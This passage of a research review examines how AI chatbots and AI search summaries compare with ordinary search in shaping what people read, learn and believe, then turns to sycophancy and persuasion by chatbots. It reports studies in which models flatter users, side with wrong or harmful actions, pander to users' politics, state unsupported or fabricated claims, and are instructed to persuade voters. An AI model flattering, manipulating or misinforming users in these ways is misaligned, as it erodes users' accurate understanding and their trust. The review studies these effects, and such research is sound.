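A more recent study, *Search or Chat?* (Yu and Karatoprak Ersen, 2026), compared a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, with a search engine that returned ordinary web results. It reports results for 194 people who looked into one of four long-running debates, including whether to ban bottled water. Before and after, participants listed arguments for and against, gave their opinion and explained it.

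Chat users learned about as many new arguments as search users and reasoned about as critically, although the researchers had predicted that they would do worse on both. Chat users added 2.77 new arguments on average and search users 2.58. Chat users' explanations scored 2.82 and search users' 2.85 on a scale from 0 to 4, which gave credit for coherence and for mentioning more than one perspective.

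Attitudes changed at almost the same rate in both groups:

| Change in attitude | Chatbot | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Strengthened | 16.3% | 17.7% |
| Weakened | 12.2% | 11.5% |
| Switched sides | 5.1% | 3.1% |

The last row represents about five people in one group and three in the other. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen treated attitudes as a side question and chose their sample size to detect a moderate difference in learning, about half a standard deviation, so they could have missed a smaller effect. About 70% of the participants lived in sub-Saharan Africa, mostly South Africa, and most had a degree, so the results may not apply to other populations.

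This time, people spent longer with the chatbot (an average of 479 seconds) than with the search engine (329 seconds), even though they sent only about three messages. Reading long answers may have taken up the extra time. The time saving that Luettgau and colleagues measured does not hold for every chatbot and task.

### Why the results differ

Sharma and colleagues, Luettgau and colleagues, and Yu and Karatoprak Ersen all measured whether opinions changed, and none of them found that a neutral or ordinary chatbot changed opinions more than search did. The contrary findings come from two other outcomes that only Sharma and colleagues measured, the slant of people's questions and their reactions to new articles. Small samples make those findings less certain and also make a real effect on opinion easier to miss.

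Results on learning are also mixed. *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) describes experiments with that result. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen note that in this research, which involved more than 10,000 participants, chat users also wrote advice that other people were less likely to adopt. Participants in the British experiment had to recognise true statements, which is easier than explaining a subject to someone else. A person could recognise true statements equally well after using either tool but explain the subject less well after a chat.

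The chatbot's source material also matters. Ash, Galletta and Opocher compared a chatbot that answers questions about ballot measures with a traditional voter guide. On questions that required reading further into the guide, people using the chatbot were 18% more accurate and took 10% less time. Finding the right passage in one long, reliable document is easier than answering questions about immigration in general.

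Chatbots do worse when they select poor material. *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News* reports that GPT-4o retrieved less relevant and more controversial articles than Google News. In its experiment with 922 people in the United States and India, GPT-4o users said they had learned more but were worse at telling true information from false. That result probably reflects the articles as much as the chat format.

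A different selection can reverse the ranking. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found in August that chatbots failed less often than search engines. NPR counted a search as a failure when the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. Which tool gives people better material depends on the topic, model and date, so an experiment that doesn't control the content can favour either one.

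The British trial's age particularly limits how well it applies today. It compared 2024 chatbots, which mostly relied on their training, with traditional search. Luettgau and colleagues point out that newer chatbots typically search the web. Search engines now often put an AI summary above the links, so many people no longer use either kind of tool the trial tested.

The task may have mattered too. Sharma and colleagues asked people to prepare an essay on a controversial question, which could encourage them to collect arguments for the position they planned to take. In the British trial, people researched topics on which they would have to judge factual statements, so they had more reason to look for accurate information and less reason to build a case.

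Finally, people rarely change their minds about familiar debates, whichever tool they use. *From SERPs to Sound* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied search pages and AI-generated podcasts and found that attitudes changed less on highly controversial topics, such as abortion, than on moderately controversial ones, such as whether mobile phone radiation is safe. In the study by Yu and Karatoprak Ersen, two-thirds of participants did not change their opinions at all, which limits how much the tools' effects could differ. Link lists had their largest effects on choices between politicians whom participants had barely heard of, and none of these three comparisons of chat with search tested a choice that unfamiliar.

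## How do AI answers change what people read?

An ordinary chatbot may change opinions no more than a search does, but it may still change what people read while forming them. People can read a chatbot's answer instead of web pages they would otherwise have opened, and the answer may draw on different pages from those a search engine would have listed. Biased link lists change opinions mainly by changing which pages people open, so an answer that changes what people read could also affect their opinions, even if nobody told the system to persuade.

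### Fewer clicks on the links

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, followed the web browsing of 900 American adults throughout March 2025. People clicked a result link in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary in only about 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

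These figures do not show that the summaries caused the difference. Google produced a summary for about 18% of the searches, more often for long queries and questions. People who ask a simple question may want only a short answer. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the length and form of each query and for each person's habits, but the queries could have differed in other ways. The researchers collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, so some people may have seen a different page from the one in the data.

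Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided both problems with a randomised experiment. In January 2026, they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop and had them install a browser extension. The extension left Google unchanged for one group; for another, it removed AI Overviews before they appeared and moved the links up to fill the space. These two groups made about 70,000 searches over two weeks, and more than 95% of the people in each noticed no change or were unsure.

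The table shows the average number of clicks per search on ordinary, unpaid links to other websites.

| Type of search | AI Overviews shown | AI Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google had an overview to show | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| – at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| – lower on the page | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Google had no overview to show | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| All searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Showing Google's AI overview reduced clicks by 38% on searches that had one, a figure Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8%. With the overview, 72% of these searches ended without a click, compared with 54% without it. Searches for which Google had no overview serve as a check, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. There, the two groups clicked at nearly the same rate. Overviews appeared for only about 42% of searches, so the reduction across all searches was about 19%.

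Only AI overviews at the top of the page reduced clicks. Position may not fully explain this, because Google decides where each overview goes, and the lower ones may appear for different kinds of questions.

Even with overviews hidden, more than half of these searches ended without a click, and people opened fewer than one page per search on average, so a summary could replace only a limited amount of reading. On average, a summary replaced about a quarter of a page visit, plus whatever people would have read in the titles and extracts on the results page. Someone deciding how to vote may open several pages, so a summary could replace more of their reading, but the experiment's first results did not separate such questions from quick look-ups.

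People who saw AI Overviews did not make up for the lost clicks by searching more. When they did click, they stayed on the website about as long as people whose overviews were hidden. Agarwal and Sen contrast this with Google's claim that AI Overviews send websites higher-quality visits. Hiding the overviews did not make people less satisfied. Both groups gave Google about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it.

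The extension sent a third group to Google's conversational AI Mode. People in this group clicked only 0.36 links per search, even though the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search. They rated Google lower, at about 3 out of 5. Many of them removed the extension or found a way around it, so those who stayed were probably unusually willing to use AI. The comparison is therefore only suggestive.

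People can click fewer links on a results page without reading less of the web overall. Gholami and colleagues found that people who adopted chatbots tended to explore more of the web, although their attention shifted between websites. The chatbots may not have caused the increase, because people may start using one when they have more to look up.

### Which sources feed the answer

People who don't click through see only what the system took from its sources. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the sources given by ordinary Google results, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's chatbot models, for 11,500 queries run in December 2025. It measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of sources that appeared in both lists by the number that appeared in either, so 0 means the lists shared no sources and 1 means they were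 identical.

Ordinary results and AI Overviews scored 0.18 on average. Each list had about nine sources, so they typically shared about three:

3 ÷ (9 + 9 − 3) = 0.2

AI Overviews and Gemini had even less in common, scoring 0.11, although Google makes both. Random variation explains little of this, because when the researchers ran the same query twice, the two sets of ordinary results scored 0.78 and the two AI Overviews scored 0.66. Conventional search engines also differ. On a related measure that gives more weight to the top results, Google's results had less in common with Bing's than with Google's own AI Overviews. Sources therefore change considerably when people switch from links to AI answers or from one search engine to another.

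The first ordinary search result came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 52.7% of queries, compared with 40.0% for the first source in an AI Overview and 32.6% for the first source in Gemini. Both AI systems were also less likely than ordinary search to use sources from government and educational institutions, and more likely to use websites that Google owns, such as YouTube.

Some of these differences are unrelated to the quality of the source. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, all of which had blocked the crawler that Google uses to collect material for its AI models. A person who asks Gemini about a news story may therefore get an answer that doesn't cite the outlets that reported it most thoroughly.

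By contrast, Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews linked to the top 1,000 sites more often than ordinary results did, and to smaller sites less often. They used a different popularity ranking from Grossman and colleagues and ran their queries in far more countries. The difference Grossman and colleagues found also nearly disappears when they count every source instead of only the first, with the top 1,000 sites supplying 37.8% of ordinary results and 36.5% of sources in AI Overviews. It is therefore unclear whether AI Overviews favour large or small websites.

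Both studies found that AI answers use somewhat less credible sources than ordinary search results, although the difference may be small. Grossman and colleagues asked what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up, was known for. Of the rated sources, 10.6% in ordinary results had a medium or low credibility rating, compared with 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini's answers. Only about half of the sources had a rating, and only about a fifth did in the data from Aral and colleagues.

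Aral and colleagues also found that AI answers contained less varied information. They used a language model to measure how similar in meaning the sentences in each AI Overview were, and did the same for the extracts in ordinary results. The AI Overview sentences were more alike than the extracts in every subject area, even after the researchers used software to rewrite both in a similar style. This fits the idea that a summary follows a single line of argument. But any continuous answer to one question repeats its subject, while a results page usually includes some irrelevant extracts, so some of the missing variety may not have been useful to readers.

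Small changes in wording can also alter an AI Overview. When Grossman and colleagues changed "what is" to "what's" or added a question mark, the overlap in sources was 29% lower for AI Overviews and 14% lower for ordinary results than when they ran an identical query twice. The more the sources changed, the more the text of the summary changed. Two people who word the same question differently may therefore read different answers.

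A summary can also go beyond its sources. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis that found about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews unsupported by the cited sources. Most of those claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated. Few readers will discover such problems if they open a cited source in only 1% of visits. Grossman and colleagues describe an AI Overview that stated, hours before the boxing match, that Jake Paul had beaten Anthony Joshua. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account made this claim. In a list of links, the account's name would have appeared next to the claim.

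### A summary that takes one side

Xu and colleagues tested how far a one-sided AI summary can sway people even when the rest of the page is balanced. They had GPT-4o write summaries that covered only benefits or only harms, and placed each one at the top or in the middle of the page. The benefits summary for raw milk, for example, listed help with digestion and protection against allergies.

Afterwards, participants rated how good or bad the product or practice was, how likely they were to use it, and whether they supported a policy to restrict it. The table shows, in standard deviations, how far each summary moved people towards its own side. The last two columns show how much further a summary moved them when it was at the top of the page than when it was in the middle.

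| Outcome | Benefits summary vs none | Harms summary vs none | Benefits: top vs middle | Harms: top vs middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Intention to use it | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Policy view | 0.04 | 0.23 | −0.02 | 0.07 |

Both summaries shifted attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Their effects on intentions and policy views were weaker, and only the harms summary had a statistically significant effect on them. A direct comparison found no reliable difference between the two summaries' effects, so these results don't show that warnings persuade better than praise.

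Putting the summary at the top of the page strengthened its effect on attitudes but made no detectable difference to intentions or policy views. A summary in the middle of the page still shifted attitudes by roughly 0.2 SD. In the browser experiment, overviews lower on the page had no detectable effect on clicks. A summary may therefore influence people who read it without changing which links they open.

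The attitudes of the two summary groups were about half a standard deviation apart. The comparison page had no summary, and no group saw a balanced one, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary AI Overview would do. The summaries also repeated points from the results, so readers could read one side's arguments twice.

The gap may have had little to do with AI authorship. In an experiment by Bink and colleagues, highlighted passages from ordinary web pages produced an even larger gap, though the participants had no strong views to begin with. Both experiments suggest that people give a lot of weight to whichever side the page presents as its answer.

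In Xu and colleagues' experiment, people spent about as long on pages with a summary as on pages without one, although the summary added 100 words. They may have read less of the results or skimmed everything faster. The experiment cannot distinguish the two because it did not track where people looked, and participants could not click on the results.

The benefits summary influenced attitudes more among people who were less familiar with the topic and among people who trusted AI more. The pattern for the harms summary was less consistent. In the browser experiment, overviews reduced clicks to websites by 0.28 per search among people who were comfortable using AI tools and by 0.15 among everyone else. People who like AI may therefore be more open to a summary's influence and less likely to check it. However, neither experiment randomly assigned these attitudes, and Xu and colleagues asked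 about familiarity and trust only after people had seen the page.

It is less clear how often real summaries favor one side. Grossman and colleagues entered 1,000 debate questions into Google, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming. When an AI Overview appeared, it opened with a yes or no 33.4% of the time, compared with 5.6% for Gemini's answers. Some of these overviews may have gone on to present both sides, which would make them more balanced than the summaries in the experiment, but many readers will still see the yes or no first.

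### False stories from foreign governments

An AI answer can also be more accurate than the links when the available pages repeat a falsehood. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or aligned groups had spread since December 2025. They asked six popular chatbots with web access and four search engines two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, one question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

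The chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. In NPR's comparison, chatbots were the least likely to leave the story entirely unchallenged, followed by ordinary search results and then AI summaries.

This comparison was generous to search engines, because a results page passed if it had a single relevant link that did not repeat the falsehood, even though a reader could easily have opened a different link. But NPR was lenient with chatbots too. When asked whether thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the false story to a French magazine that had never published it, and did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR did not count such answers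 as debunkings, but because they challenged the story in some way, they probably did not count as failures in the comparison with search.

AI summaries varied widely by company. Google's debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing also showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, while Google showed one for all but three. Chatbots and AI summaries both replace links with a written answer, but chatbots did better than the links and AI summaries did worse. The quality of the answer therefore seems to depend more on the model and how it handles its sources than on the written format. AI answers generally cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines listed them, so the chatbots' advantage probably came from how they used their sources rather than from avoiding bad ones.

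The test covered only 15 stories, all in English. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the answers marked as failures contained useful context and links. NewsGuard had already fact-checked every story, so chatbots may do worse on claims that nobody has examined. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

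The choice of chatbot also matters. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. A refusal doesn't correct the claim, but it is less likely to spread it than an answer that repeats it.

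Aral and colleagues cite two randomised experiments in which AI search tools halved the time people spent on a task. When the AI was right, people were about as accurate as with ordinary search, but they relied on the AI too much when it was wrong.

### Shallower knowledge from the same facts

People may learn less from an AI answer than from links, even when the answer is accurate and balanced. Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven studies, most of which asked people to research a topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, and then write advice for a friend. Participants were randomly assigned to use either a chatbot or ordinary Google links, and could search or ask follow-up questions for as long as they liked.

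Chatbot users felt that they had learned less and put less effort into the advice they wrote. Their advice was shorter and more generic, with fewer facts. The researchers assessed the depth of people's knowledge using their own reports, human judges' opinions and text-analysis software, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*.

Melumad and Yun found that chatbot users ended up with shallower knowledge than people who used search links, even when both groups received identical facts. The format itself therefore appears to have caused at least part of the difference, rather than just the chatbot offering less varied information. In another experiment, everyone used Google, and people who learned from an AI Overview also did worse than those who learned from the links. Melumad attributes the difference to effort, because people who use links have to interpret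 several sources and combine them for themselves.

These studies measured knowledge and advice, so they are only indirectly relevant to persuasion. Someone who has compared several sources may be better prepared to question a one-sided argument later than someone who remembers only a summary. This is plausible, but studying advice about a vegetable garden tests it only weakly.

When Melumad and Yun tested a version of ChatGPT that gave live web links with its summaries, people who had read a summary still had little motivation to explore the original sources. Their knowledge was also shallower than that of people who had used ordinary Google links.

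## Can a chatbot shift views without being told to?

Ordinary chatbots can shift people's views without being instructed to persuade. They could agree with each user, which would push people further towards the side they already favour. Or they could lean towards the same side whoever is asking, which would push everyone in the same direction. An answer's detail and tone also affect how far it moves people. In many experiments on these effects, researchers instructed the chatbot to agree, disagree or sound confident, so the results show how people respond to that behaviour but not how often ordinary chatbots behave that way.

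### How training rewards agreement

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or balance, comes partly from training on human approval. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, agreement raises the score and training makes it more common, even if nobody asks for flattery.

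According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, Anthropic researchers found in 2023 that preference models often score a well-written answer that confirms a user's misconception higher than a more accurate one that contradicts it. The brief also describes how OpenAI launched a sycophantic model because of "positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

A search engine can learn from users' clicks, but it can only choose and order pages that other people have written. Leung and Urminsky showed that a loaded query can still return one-sided results, but the list does not comment on the user's opinion, and the publishers wrote their pages without knowing who would read them. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, distinguish between filtering existing material and generating new material on demand. A chatbot can write a new argument to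 fit each message the user sends.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how often 11 models take the user's side, using three sets of personal statements and questions. The first set contained general requests for advice. Human advisers endorsed the person's actions 39% of the time, and the models did so far more often. The second set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The third set contained statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

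The paper's headline claim is that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". The 49% seems to be the average gap in percentage points across the three sets (48, 51 and 47), not a relative increase. For the Reddit posts, the human rate was zero because the researchers chose only posts that the community had condemned. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Agreement in political conversations

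Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people in total for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with an ordinary version, a second with a version told to validate their views, and a third with a version told to question them. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 on abortion, immigration and universal health care.

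Talking to the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the questioning one had the opposite effect. People preferred the validating chatbot and considered it unbiased, but considered the questioning one highly biased. Both chatbots had instructions to take a side, so these results do not show that an ordinary chatbot makes people more extreme. They fit the earlier experiment by Sharma and colleagues, in which attitudes moved noticeably only when the chatbot shared the user's view. Luettgau and colleagues found no average effect of a sycophantic prompt, but their analysis could easily have missed such an effect.

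The third experiment separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation, which usually come together in a sycophantic answer. Some chatbots gave facts supporting their position, and others only validated or disagreed with the user's views. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable, which may keep people coming back.

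### Agreement about personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues tested a different kind of opinion, people's judgement of their own behaviour. In two experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be wrong, then read one reply that either supported or criticised them. In a third, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the reverse, according to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

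The table shows how much higher or lower people scored with the supportive replies than with the critical ones, on seven-point scales. Willingness to repair the relationship covers apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
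| Imagined dispute, reply credited to an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither a friendlier tone nor telling people that a human had written the reply detectably changed these effects. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read supportive ones. The supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which again suggests that it matters what a sycophantic answer leaves out.

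None of the three experiments included a neutral reply, so the differences between groups may reflect criticism making people humbler as well as support making them more self-righteous. Cheng and colleagues say that people often took neutral replies as approval, so a neutral group would have been hard to create. The supportive chatbot was realistic in that it endorsed users about as often as commercial models do. In the live experiment, no outsider judged who had been at fault, so the people who felt more in the right were not necessarily mistaken.

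People rated the supportive replies 9–15% higher in quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would use the system again. This gives developers a commercial reason to keep sycophancy, besides the effect of training.

### Why agreement can mislead a careful person

Someone can reason correctly and still become more confident in a wrong idea. Batista and Griffiths show this with a number puzzle in which people see the sequence 2-4-6 and guess the rule behind it. The real rule is that all three numbers are even. If a person guesses "even numbers going up by two", a chatbot trying to match that guess might offer 8-10-12 as another example.

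The example fits both rules, but it looks like strong evidence for the guess. If the numbers run from 1 to 20, only eight sequences of even numbers go up by two, while there are 1,000 ways to list three even numbers in any order, counting repeats. A random sequence would therefore be 8-10-12 one time in 8 under the guessed rule and one time in 1,000 under the real one. A person who thought the two rules equally likely should now favour the guess by:

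(1/8) ÷ (1/1,000) = 125 to 1

This reasoning would be sound if the chatbot had picked its example at random from those that fit the real rule. But it picked the example to fit the person's guess, so the person is now more than 99% sure of a wrong answer.

Batista and Griffiths also prove a more general result. Call the first sequence *d₀*, the chatbot's example *d₁*, and the probability that a person gives to a rule *p*(rule). If people state guesses in proportion to how likely they think them, and the chatbot draws each example from the stated guess, then on average:

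*p*(rule | *d₀*, *d₁*) = *p*(rule | *d₀*)

The group's average belief is the same after the chatbot's example as before, so the group gets no closer to the truth. But each person who keeps receiving examples that fit one guess becomes more certain of it. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a similar model in which validation encourages the user to propose a bolder version of the idea, which the chatbot also validates.

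Batista and Griffiths tested the puzzle on 557 people, who each played three rounds with GPT-5.1. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Chose sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Praised and validated the person's thinking | 11.8% |
| Chose sequences that confirmed the guess | 8.4% |
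| Had no special instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses, and it raised their confidence by a similar amount. This is some of the clearest evidence that a chatbot can mislead people in this way without a sycophantic prompt. The version told to give praise did no worse than the ordinary one, so the choice of examples probably mattered more than the tone. But the ordinary chatbot may have just continued with sequences that resembled 2-4-6, which would have the same effect without any tendency to please the user. A five-minute number puzzle also differs greatly from a political opinion, where people have other sources and reasons to care.

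### When information outweighs agreement

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that sycophancy does not usually entrench people's views. Its 1,500 participants received AI advice on 30 kinds of decision, including moral choices, strategic choices and questions with a correct answer. On average, the advice moved people away from their initial leanings. Most of the experts surveyed had predicted the opposite.

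The model was still sycophantic. It flattered users and gave more reasons for doing what they were already inclined to do. But its advice also contained useful information, which generally outweighed the flattery. A more sycophantic version moved people less from their initial leanings, so sycophancy did affect decisions.

This result is compatible with those of Rathje and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, whose sycophantic chatbots were instructed to take the user's side. Such instructions limit how much information the chatbot can offer that might change the user's mind. Schwardmann's basic version was about as sycophantic as leading models normally are, so it is a better guide to ordinary use. Schwardmann also reports that leading models are not becoming more sycophantic.

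The studies seem to disagree about whether people want flattery, but they gave people different choices. Rathje and colleagues compared a chatbot that agreed with people's beliefs to one that challenged them, and Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval. Schwardmann found that people did not prefer more sycophancy. People may dislike a chatbot that argues with them without wanting one that flatters them more than usual.

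### Ordinary conversations and deliberative polls

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) is the broadest test of how ordinary chatbots influence political views. It compares chatbot conversations with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. Organisers survey participants before and after. Hewitt and colleagues chose these polls as a standard because people who disagree about a policy might still accept deliberation of this kind as a fair way to change one's mind.

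The experiment involved 4,088 Americans, six models (including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4) and 65 proposals from earlier deliberative polls. About half of the proposals concerned how AI chatbots should behave, and the rest covered elections, climate, taxes and benefits. Three-quarters of the participants were assigned to discuss a set of proposals with a chatbot given only minimal instructions to act as a discussion partner. The others chatted about travel.

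About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on the questions about chatbots. These averages count movement in either direction and include the ordinary variation that appears when people answer twice, but the shifts were significantly larger than those in the travel group. They were modest compared with the effects of chatbots told to persuade.

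Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. This relationship held within political parties and among people who started with similar attitudes, so the chatbots were probably not just strengthening what each person already believed. The travel group showed no such relationship. Hewitt and colleagues see the relationship as a sign that the influence was broadly beneficial. That conclusion is less certain than the result, because two processes can move opinions in the same direction for different reasons.

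Unlike the deliberative polls, the chatbots did not bring people's opinions closer together. The standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 points after the conversations but fell by 0.13 in the polls. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed with the chatbots (up 0.03). The increase in spread did not differ significantly from that in the travel group, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the chatbots failed to reduce polarisation than that they increased it.

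Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason, but they did not test it. Another possibility is that people in a deliberative poll talk with others who disagree with them, which a one-to-one conversation with a chatbot does not reproduce. Schwardmann's participants did move away from their initial leanings, but they were making decisions across many subjects, not only giving opinions on public policy.

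### Chatbots that argue back

If agreement can entrench people, disagreement might make them reconsider. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 83 students in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*. Each student spent about five minutes discussing whether economic growth helps protect the environment with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, a much older model. The researchers prompted the chatbot to oppose the student's arguments, reinforce them or give one argument on each side.

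| Chatbot | Changed opinion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 16 of 27 | 59% |
| Balanced | 9 of 29 | 31% |
| Reinforcing | 9 of 27 | 33% |

Moving from "agree" to "not sure" counted as a change of opinion, so these figures do not mean 59% of people switched sides. Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant, and with so few participants, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 53 percentage points. A third of participants changed their opinion even when the chatbot agreed with them. Many may have held their first opinion loosely, but the experiment had no group without a chatbot to show how many would have changed anyway.

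Participants trusted the opposing chatbot less, although many described its reasoning as strong. Everyone then discussed the same question with a member of the research team who disagreed with them. People who had used the reinforcing chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of their replies, compared with 31% for those who had used the opposing one. Talking to an agreeable chatbot therefore did not make people more combative with a human opponent, at least a few minutes later.

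### Political slant without instructions

A chatbot can also give different users different political information. *AI Pandering* tested chatbots with simulated users who held varying political views. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60–90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on the user's ideology. The effect was strongest for users with extreme views.

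Some slants do not depend on the user's politics. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that six chatbots backed a policy about 70% of the time when the question described it as already existing, but about 34% of the time when it presented the same trade-off as a new proposal. If this applies to bottled water bans, a resident who asks whether to keep one could get a different recommendation from a resident who asks whether to introduce one. The chatbots showed no clear bias of this kind in advice on recipes or home heating.

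These tests measure what chatbots write, not whether it changes readers' minds. In experiments that do measure people's opinions, researchers have usually slanted the AI's text on purpose. Song and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with an AI assistant that suggested text favouring one side became more likely to adopt that side's position. This shows that slanted suggestions can influence people, but the slant in an ordinary assistant may be weaker or less consistent.

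Switching to another chatbot may not protect users much. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, the six models had similar effects on people's views, even though users rated them quite differently for accuracy and enjoyment. If most models share a slant, it could move public opinion in one direction without any single company standing out.

### Detail and confidence

Two answers that take the same position can have different effects depending on how they are written. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 Americans to judge factual claims and controversial opinions before and after reading a short AI answer. Low-detail answers contained one fact and one source, while high-detail answers had at least two of each, plus statistics. The researchers also prompted the model to hedge ("I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro"), use a neutral tone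 or sound certain, without changing the substance.

On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' beliefs moved towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after a hedged answer, 15.6 after a neutral one and 13.2 after a highly confident one. Only the neutral tone made people significantly more likely to switch sides than the hedged one did, although Wu and colleagues had predicted that more confidence would always have more influence. The model used the neutral tone, the most influential of the three, by default and without special instruction.

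More detailed answers also moved beliefs further, by about 3.7 points in the researchers' statistical model. This is partly because they gave people more facts and sources. The differences in confidence better isolate the effect of wording.

The answers had less effect on opinions than on factual claims (10.9 points compared with 15.4), and less effect on people who were more certain at the start. For factual claims the AI was always right, so moving towards its position made people more accurate. For opinions, the researchers had the AI argue for the participant's view half the time and against it half the time, and the share of participants on the AI's side rose from 50% to 65%. Nearly all participants already had at least moderate trust in AI, so a more sceptical group might have moved less.

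## How persuasive is a chatbot that is told to persuade?

A single short conversation with a chatbot told to persuade can shift political attitudes by roughly 2 to 13 points on a 0-to-100 scale. In the largest experiments, chatbots moved people further than campaign advertisements or expert human persuaders did, although most of the effect faded within months. These studies compare chatbots with people, prepared text, advertisements or no persuasion, but not with link lists. They therefore show how much a chatbot can persuade when told to, but not how much of that effect a biased page of links could match.

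### Voters in three elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. More than 2,000 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, then chatted for about six minutes with an AI model that argued for one of them. Participants knew that the model would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

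In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai put the average shift at 2 to 3 points. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, which Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, describe as roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. That ratio is approximate because the advertising figures come from separate experiments with different participants. Shifts were larger in Canada and Poland. Scientific American reports that the largest shift came from a test with only 500 people, who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Those participants probably had less settled views on the measure than on Trump.

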